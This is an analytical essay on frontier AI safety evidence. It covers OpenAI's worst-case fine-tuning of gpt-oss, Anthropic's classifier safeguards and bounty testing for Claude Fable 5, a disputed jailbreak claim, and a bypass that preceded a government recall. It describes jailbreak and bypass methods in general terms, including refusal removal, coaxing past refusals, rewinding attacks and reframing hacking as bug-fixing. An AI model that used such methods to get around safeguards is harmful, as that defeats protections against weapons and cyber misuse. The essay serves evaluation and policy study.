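A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reworded its threshold for new kinds of biological weapons. The threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz, who reviewed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects any leading company whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find another way around it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's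 and OpenAI's release decisions have looked good so far, but wants a much higher bar for changing the rules, especially when a release is pending.

A numerical T would make such a change easier to see, though it would not prevent it. A threshold of 400 expected deaths is clearly looser than one of 200, whereas outsiders can argue about whether "functionally substitute" is looser than "significantly help". A company would also have to say publicly how many expected deaths it considers acceptable, which may be one reason to prefer a threshold in words.

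### The closest company counterpart

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is the closest published counterpart to this safety case, and its chapter on known chemical and biological weapons has many of the same parts. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's ability intact. It monitors black markets and pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, more than the $30,000 limit for the novice in the example.

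Anthropic had earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every 5 to 10. By February, it knew of none since launching its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. However, jailbreaks that testers had reported privately took longer to fix than it had hoped, which is a reason for caution about any argument that depends on a one-month response.

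The chapter doesn't convert these estimates into expected harm. It rates the risk as "very low but not negligible", and readers can't tell how that rating would change if jailbreaks were available twice as often. The worked example suggests that the conversion matters. If a public jailbreak were available on one day in 10, a crude average of the two uplift figures would be 0.9 × 132 + 0.1 × 1,282 ≈ 247 deaths a year, which is above the illustrative T.

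Anthropic has a good reply to this simple average, which is that an attacker who needs months of help gains little from a jailbreak that works only now and then. But it also acknowledges that an attacker might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, and it is less confident in its safeguards in that case. An explicit uplift model would show how much of the "very low" rating depends on the assumption that attackers need months of help.

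The August 2026 report moved closer to the safety case's method, but for a different risk. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on LessWrong, Anthropic defines the risk from misaligned models as expected catastrophic harm and breaks it into parts. The commentary describes the treatment of chemical and biological weapons as less formalised.

The same report disclosed a problem that the February assessment had missed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, and the company thinks it very unlikely that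 the gap increased real-world risk. But it raised its February risk rating from very low to low, and said it now considered it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

The example safety case would have been vulnerable to the same mistake. It requires the tested safeguards to be no stronger than the deployed ones, and it requires the developer to keep the deployed safeguards in place throughout. Anthropic's February report had not considered the contractor platforms. The classifiers added no evasion time for people using those platforms, and red teaming the public product could not have revealed this.

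## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the most dangerous version before publishing the weights

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models that anyone could download, run and alter. Such a release removes almost every protection in the example safety case, because a developer can't ban accounts, monitor requests or fix a jailbreak within a month when the model runs on someone else's computer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can't add safeguards later or revoke access. In the example, uplift would jump to its level without safeguards, and the developer couldn't bring it back down.

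The developer therefore has to look for the worst case before release, and tests of the model as released don't reveal it. In a test with known jailbreaks, 98–99% of gpt-oss-120b's responses were safe. On a set of questions about biological threats, it scored about 0% because it always refused. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further, the model beat the expert baseline of 20% on the same questions.

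In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built the versions of gpt-oss-120b that an attacker might build. They made one version as capable as they could in biology and another as capable as they could in cybersecurity, and kept both private. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Developers of earlier open-weight models had instead estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused requests.

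### Results for biology and cybersecurity

The team compared the altered versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's own tests.

| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | Above the 20% baseline | Worse | About level with all three |
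| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | Below the 80% baseline | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | Below the 54% baseline | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Below the 36.4% baseline | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much, and o3 came first on that test in the model card, which used the final release version.

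SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with web browsing. These results are slightly less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests, where the model mostly scored below o3. However, in its wider assessment, SecureBio ranked the model below o3 for reliability and depth.

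The cybersecurity version improved very little. On professional-level hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each, it scored 3 percentage points below o3. None of the models could complete an attack unaided in any of five simulated networks.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far more attempts would take an attacker. They adjusted the formula for independent attempts to

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

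where α reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. From the fitted curve, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code for weaknesses offline, but it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

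OpenAI released the model after concluding that it met two conditions: the altered versions stayed below High, the company's lower danger threshold, and the release would not significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. The High threshold for biology uses a fixed 2021 baseline, while the second condition uses the open models available on the day of release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines and notes that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean.

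### Below the High threshold

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered versions did not reach High in either field. Much of the argument relies on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. The altered gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, so it should be below High too. This is reasonable, but it depends on o3 having been rated correctly.

That rating was a close call in biology. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's method, points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests how well a model can find mistakes in lab protocols, so the rating depended heavily on that skill. OpenAI then added TroubleshootingBench, where o3 also scored below the experts.

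METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not that either model was below High.

The outside review had other limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says these terms did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

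Within those limits, the review improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other, the request for clear criteria. In one fix, OpenAI replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance. Across all its outside reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. This is good evidence that the test was competently designed, but it isn't outside approval of the release.

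### Little beyond existing open models

On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. One exception was TroubleshootingBench, where even the unaltered gpt-oss beat all three of the other models. The comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI gave only its own model extra training and web browsing, and this strengthens the finding that existing models come close on most tests.

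The baseline also changed during the study. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had decided a few weeks earlier, the same model with the same scores might have failed the second condition.

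This is a small example of the main objection to judging a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what is already available. Suppose each new open model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous capabilities, and companies ignore any increase below 5 points. After ten releases, the best open model scores 30 points higher, but companies have ignored every increase. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

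The first condition is supposed to stop this rise, but it can do so only if the limit stays fixed. OpenAI's exception for competitors' risky releases could weaken that limit. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found similar provisions in several companies' frameworks, though the researchers consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. A company that uses such a provision makes its limit, too, depend on what rivals release.

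Defenders of the marginal rule can reply that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally capable one. It would also deprive researchers and businesses of a model they could study, adapt and run on their own machines. This is a strong argument for a single company that can't influence its rivals, but it works less well for the industry as a whole. If five companies finish equally dangerous models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its release adds little to the risk from the other four, although together they have created all of it. The first company to release such a model can't use the argument either, because attackers don't yet have an equivalent to download.

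Two models with the same test scores can differ in how useful they are to attackers. If one is cheaper to run or easier to retrain, more people could use the same ability. Gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller version runs on machines with 16 GB. Wallace and colleagues considered only test scores, and they list ease of retraining among the factors they left out.

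### How bad was the worst case?

OpenAI's team assumed a well-funded attacker. The original training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $4.2 million at an illustrative $2 an hour, so the attacker could have spent about as much on computing as OpenAI did. The team also used its best training methods and tried several other ways to improve the cybersecurity results, none of which added more than four percentage points.

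Even so, a determined attacker might do better. The training sets were small, and the software that let the model use tools was basic. Many failures on the hacking tasks had little to do with hacking skill. The model managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too early. Better agent software could fix some of that without changing the weights. The model card says that its cybersecurity results probably represent lower bounds on what the model can do, which is hard to reconcile with calling them a worst case.

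The budget limit also offers less protection than it seems to, because people can pass the model on. METR notes that the study did not cover actors with more resources, and gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. Someone could later misuse that version without the start-up's money or expertise. The relevant budget is therefore that of the richest person or company willing to share an improved copy.

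Attack methods also improve after a release. When a stronger attacker exposed weaknesses in Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic could still add safeguards to the product. OpenAI cannot do that for gpt-oss, whose weights will be available to people using the methods of 2027 and later. The study supports only the narrower claim that a very capable team with a large budget could not push the model much past o3 in mid-2025. That was useful evidence for the release, and much better evidence than a refusal rate.

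### Open-weight releases since

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policies in several countries, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

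The nearest 2026 counterpart came from the AI company Thinking Machines, which released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests by four outside organisations and versions of the models trained to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It called such a finding "important but not sufficient" and also considered whether the models would make harmful abilities easier to use. The post gives no scores, and its test of the worst case was weaker than OpenAI's because the altered versions it describes had their refusals removed but did not receive the further specialist training that OpenAI used.

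Outsiders have also tested models that were already public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. The lack of refusals makes casual misuse easier, but a determined attacker could have removed any refusals anyway. The more important finding is that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on those tasks.

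Estimates of the overall gap are similar. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that labs may have reached those scores earlier with private models.

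The gap in cybersecurity appears somewhat wider. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind. The two teams used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened again. If a lag of that size holds, then by about spring 2027 open models will match the cybersecurity ability that OpenAI rated Critical in September 2026.

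Open models have already moved well beyond the 2025 results, so the zero scores from that year are a poor guide to what they can do now. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. This task was different from the simulated networks of 2025.

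These advances could make OpenAI's two conditions conflict. In July 2025, the company was already treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology. Given how far open models usually lag behind closed ones, the best of them have probably reached that level since, although general scores can't confirm it. A new model that matched them would add little to what is already available, but it would fail the first condition. A company that kept both conditions would have to withhold the model even while equally capable ones remained available. If it dropped the first, it would no longer have any reason to withhold a model that only matched its rivals.

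Thinking Machines proposes an intermediate step in which customers retrain a model on the developer's servers. Customers get much of the benefit of open weights, while the developer can still monitor use and revoke access. For a model near the High threshold, this seems a better first release than publishing the weights, because the developer can reverse it if the worst-case test missed something.

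## The release of Claude Fable 5: what "no universal jailbreak" claimed

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can release it with dangerous abilities and rely on safeguards to block them, an option OpenAI gave up with gpt-oss. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the best-known evidence for its decision was that 1,000 hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had first based a release on this kind of evidence a year earlier.

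### The precedent: Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which required stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed them, but it could not yet place the model well below its danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its policy required ASL-3 protections for any such model. According to GovAI, the policy also committed the company to pause if it could not provide adequate protections.

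The policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. As in its later Risk Report, Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's ability intact. It did not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks or keep the model from revealing single well-known facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic acknowledged that one could read the policy more strictly, but argued that a stricter reading would be too burdensome for the risk it removed.

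The evidence came mostly from people attacking early versions of the classifiers. In the first study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A later public challenge set eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50.

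Anthropic therefore knew that people could find universal jailbreaks for classifiers of this kind. It argued that such jailbreaks would be slow to find, rarely public and quick to fix. It offered up to $26,000 for a new one, or about $520 an hour for a 50-hour search. In one test, retraining the classifiers on earlier attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, but deploying it could take days.

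The testers had not attacked the system Anthropic released, a weakness that returned in 2026. The released classifiers were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to beat. Anthropic also argued that jailbroken answers had much less detail than those of an unprotected model. This was true on seven of the eight questions, but testers moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the scores don't show how good the answers could have become.

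In February 2026, Anthropic stopped defining fixed safety levels for future models. It explained that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It added that the tests didn't show that the risk was high. The ASL-3 protections remain as a minimum, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits Anthropic to classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. Beyond that minimum, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but doesn't specify what the argument must contain.

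### One model, two products

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners who defend important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public with new classifiers. Mythos 5, the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the partners who already had Mythos Preview.

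In Anthropic's tests on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the model without its classifiers produced a working attack in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, which was already public. Anthropic still placed the model in the lower of its two risk tiers for cybersecurity, and said it chose to add safeguards because the scores were so strong.

Fable's cybersecurity protection works in two stages. A quick check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told about the switch. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal by default but can choose the same fallback.

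The decision about biology was harder. Anthropic treated the model as able to help people make known biological weapons, as it had with earlier models. For new kinds of weapons, it concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". One reason was a 16-hour exercise in which six teams used the model to plan a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one.

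Anthropic had switched from the "significantly help" threshold to the "functionally substitute" one on 26 May, two weeks before the release. Anthropic writes in the system card's summary that the unprotected model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such a model would probably have crossed the old threshold.

The change may have made little practical difference. Anthropic extended Fable's classifiers to most requests about biology and chemistry, which is close to what its policy now plans for a model past the threshold. But the change allowed Anthropic to say in public, truthfully, that its most capable model was below the threshold.

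### Evidence from ordinary use

Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8. This typical-case result measures how often the safeguards interrupt users. It isn't a false positive rate, because some of the blocked requests were presumably harmful. It is also an average over all users, so a biologist may trigger the classifiers every day even if someone writing marketing copy never does.

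A second typical-case test used plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas, without any jailbreak. Fable 5 responded safely to 96.94% of them and Opus 4.8 to 97.46%, both without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its chat app. Fable 5 did slightly worse despite its new safeguards, probably because most of the areas don't involve hacking or biology. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 behaved appropriately 58% of the time without the app's instructions and 96% with them. A finding of "no universal jailbreak" for hacking is not evidence about how the model behaves in either of these tests.

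Anthropic also ran Fable 5 on 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the engine of the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 steps. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers, so the result shows only that they recognise undisguised hacking attempts.

### Evidence from determined attackers

For the worst-case tests, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic hacking tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so if an attacker failed to get a task done, the safeguards were the likely reason. Gray Swan ran two bounty competitions, one public and one private. AISI and several firms, including Trajectory Labs, also tested the safeguards.

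| Test | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 publicly known jailbreaks | Fable 5 | Single harmful requests from a fixed set | 0% answered |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | Five days to adapt one jailbreak, five more on another method | One working Firefox attack and some simpler tasks, none universal |
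| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then parts of longer tasks |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed |

The 1,000 hours came from the public bounty, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. The two models shared a classifier, but the quick check in front of it had to be trained separately for each model, using the same data, so the two systems were not identical. Testing on a stand-in is a reasonable way to get more attempts before a launch, as long as readers know about it.

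Fable 5 itself received much less bounty testing. The public participants made about 100 attempts an hour. At that pace, the 2,000 private submissions would have taken about 20 hours, though private testers may well have spent longer on each one.

If every hour of searching had the same chance of success, finding nothing in 1,000 hours would mean, with 95% confidence, that participants like these need at least 330 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. Finding nothing in 20 hours would put the minimum at only about seven hours. Neither figure applies to the best attackers, who were much faster than average in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex campaign.

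The bounty rules also limited participants. They could not connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after the classifier blocked it. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and it completed 5% of its tasks on Fable. Anthropic plays this down because some of the tasks were simple and had harmless uses too. The same attacker completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. This comparison is more useful than the 5% figure alone because it holds the attacker and tasks fixed, and it is good evidence that Fable's safeguards were much stronger.

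The 0% result against 30 public jailbreaks is the least informative about a determined attacker, because it came from a fixed list and covered only single requests. AISI's testers could adapt their approach, and within a few hours they found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single hacking questions.

AISI then spent about two more days extending this jailbreak to agents. The jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it through a complete long task. AISI was still working on this when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned against comparing these results with the six hours its experts had needed for GPT-5.5 and concluding that Fable 5 was several times harder to break, because the test was short and the team had to spend part of it adapting its methods to longer tasks.

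### What counted as universal

Whether AISI had found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. In the system card, the term means a jailbreak that unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once. In the launch post, Anthropic defined it as a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards, and reported that outside organisations had found none "on long-form agentic tasks so far".

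AISI's first jailbreak worked on questions about finding and exploiting flaws, so it may have been fairly general for single answers, but it did not work reliably for agents. Anthropic had a good reason to care most about agents, because a model that carries out an attack by itself is more dangerous than one that answers questions about hacking. Even so, a reader who saw only "no universal jailbreak" would not learn that expert testers could already get harmful single answers.

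The definition of "universal jailbreak" had also changed since Opus 4, when a tester had to get eight questions about chemical weapons answered. That earlier definition suited a weapons project that needs dozens of answers over several months. Because the subject, the tasks and the definition were all different, the four universal jailbreaks of 2025 and the zero of 2026 do not show that the classifiers had become unbeatable.

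All the tests in the table concerned cybersecurity, so they provide no direct evidence of how hard Fable's new biology classifiers were to bypass. For biology, Anthropic relied on wide coverage and on protections it had been running since 2025. It also warned that a very capable state attacker might get the unprotected model by stealing its weights, which jailbreak testing could not rule out. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and very uncertain.

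### How Anthropic combined the results

In the card, Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but it did not argue that nobody could break them. In the launch post, it said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that Anthropic could detect and stop the attacker before large-scale use. Its argument relied on attack testing, monitoring and quick repairs.

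The typical-case results helped determine how strict the classifiers could be. False positives inconvenience users less when Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request than when it goes unanswered. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Because over 95% of sessions were unaffected, Anthropic could accept many false positives in biology and security and plan to reduce them later.

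To improve detection, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. An attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, and a company that deletes each conversation immediately may never see the pattern. Anthropic said that it would not train models on this data, would log each time a person looked at it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

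The test results fit the estimate of several days fairly well. AISI had partial success after two to three days, and Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt a jailbreak for one serious task. But several days leaves little room for error, since an attacker with a financial motive can easily spend a week. The release therefore depended on how quickly Anthropic could notice and fix jailbreaks, which the attack tests did not measure. The repair times from 2025 are encouraging, but they start when Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, and a cyberattack may take only hours.

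The evidence supported releasing Fable 5 with close monitoring better than it supported a claim that its dangerous abilities were inaccessible. Fable 5 also withstood FAR.AI's later tests, which counts in its favour.

### From system card to headline

The system card was fairly candid about the limits of the evidence. The launch post was shorter and left out several of them.

| Subject | System card | Launch post |
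|---|---|---|
| Length of the bounty | An estimate "on the order of 1,000 hours" | "Over 1,000 hours" |
| Model attacked in the public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated |
| Narrow jailbreaks found in the bounty | Two | Not stated |
| AISI's result | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, and partial success on longer tasks | Progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test |

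The most important omission is which model was attacked. Without it, a reader will naturally assume that people spent 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* described the result as testing of Fable 5.

Anthropic also treated results from the stand-in inconsistently. In the launch post, it counted failed attacks on Opus 4.8 as evidence for Fable 5, but it also wrote that on complex and realistic tasks it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak "on our production system". That was literally true, but Trajectory Labs had jailbroken the stand-in, Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards, to produce a working Firefox attack. If Anthropic counted the failed attacks on the stand-in, it should have counted this successful one too.

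The post did acknowledge that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. In the card, Anthropic likewise called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Much of the press coverage omitted this essential qualification. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described the model as lacking abilities that were only blocked. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5, and anyone who got past the classifiers could use them.

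Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quoted Penn as saying Anthropic was "feeling more confident" in its guardrails. Nolan restated this as confidence that the guardrails were enough to keep dangerous skills out of the wrong hands. He mentioned extensive red teaming but gave no results, so readers could not judge whether the confidence was justified.

Axios also reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives from Fable. The fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't do much harm, but Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of the short hacking tasks. Opus 4.8 also reproduced 78.1% of known software flaws in a test where Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8%. The fallback removes the new model's extra ability but leaves users with whatever Opus 4.8 could already do.

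### The jailbreak claim of 10 June

On 10 June, the day after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the evidence was screenshots with information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it.

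Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that a real jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and does not switch off the separate classifiers. Anthropic added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. It also said a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

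The two sides were partly using different definitions of "jailbreak." Getting around a refusal is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, because training a model to refuse is itself a safeguard, but it is not a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's sense if the classifiers still work. Some subjects in the screenshots, such as psychological manipulation, are also outside the new classifiers' scope, so answers about them aren't evidence of whether the classifiers work.

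The published evidence didn't refute Anthropic's narrower claim. A set of screenshots can't establish that a method works across most hacking tasks, as a universal jailbreak must. But readers had to take much of Anthropic's reply on trust. Only Anthropic could check from its records which model had produced each answer, and it also judged whether the information was harmful. An outside expert with access to the records and the answers could have settled the matter more convincingly.

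The episode shows why the word "universal" should stay in the claim. Anthropic could defend saying that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but "nobody has jailbroken Fable 5" would have been false before the launch, because AISI had already got harmful answers to single questions.

Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June after a US export-control order. Its 30 June announcement of their return, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reported that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 "at the time of writing" and that expert researchers were still looking for one.

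## The recall of Claude Fable 5, and a scale for rating jailbreaks

A US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its public release. The order followed a report of a bypass much smaller than a universal jailbreak, which nobody had found. The dispute over the bypass's severity led Anthropic to propose a scale for rating jailbreaks.

### The order and the return

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also offers Claude models through its cloud service, found the bypass. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave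 the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was.

The written export control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

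On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

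On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had gone further and written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company had since tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

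Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. In a passage Willison quotes, she explains that after a refusal the researchers asked for help to "fix this code", then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches. She argues that defenders need exactly this help, and that nobody can remove it without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research ...".

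One way to test a patch is to run the attack and see whether it still works, so the same script can serve as both the test and a demonstration of the attack. Moussouris and the government may therefore have been describing the same output.

The government's side of the story comes mostly from unnamed sources. Sources told Axios that Amazon's researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. One person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said the recall would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

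Neither Amazon nor the government made the report public, and Anthropic says the order gave no specifics, so outsiders don't know how many attempts the researchers needed, how serious the flaws were or exactly what the exploit code did. They also don't know what the other companies told officials, or what Fable 5 had to achieve before the government lifted the controls. Moussouris is the closest thing to an independent witness, but Anthropic chose who would see the report.

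### Should a bypass lead to a recall?

Anthropic objected that recalling models over a narrow potential jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This is right if any demonstrated bypass is enough to justify a recall. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its 2025 report, and in late July *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that an attacker could break two rival models for under $300 each. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis by a security practitioner, also cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof still leaves room for safeguards that take an attacker months to beat.

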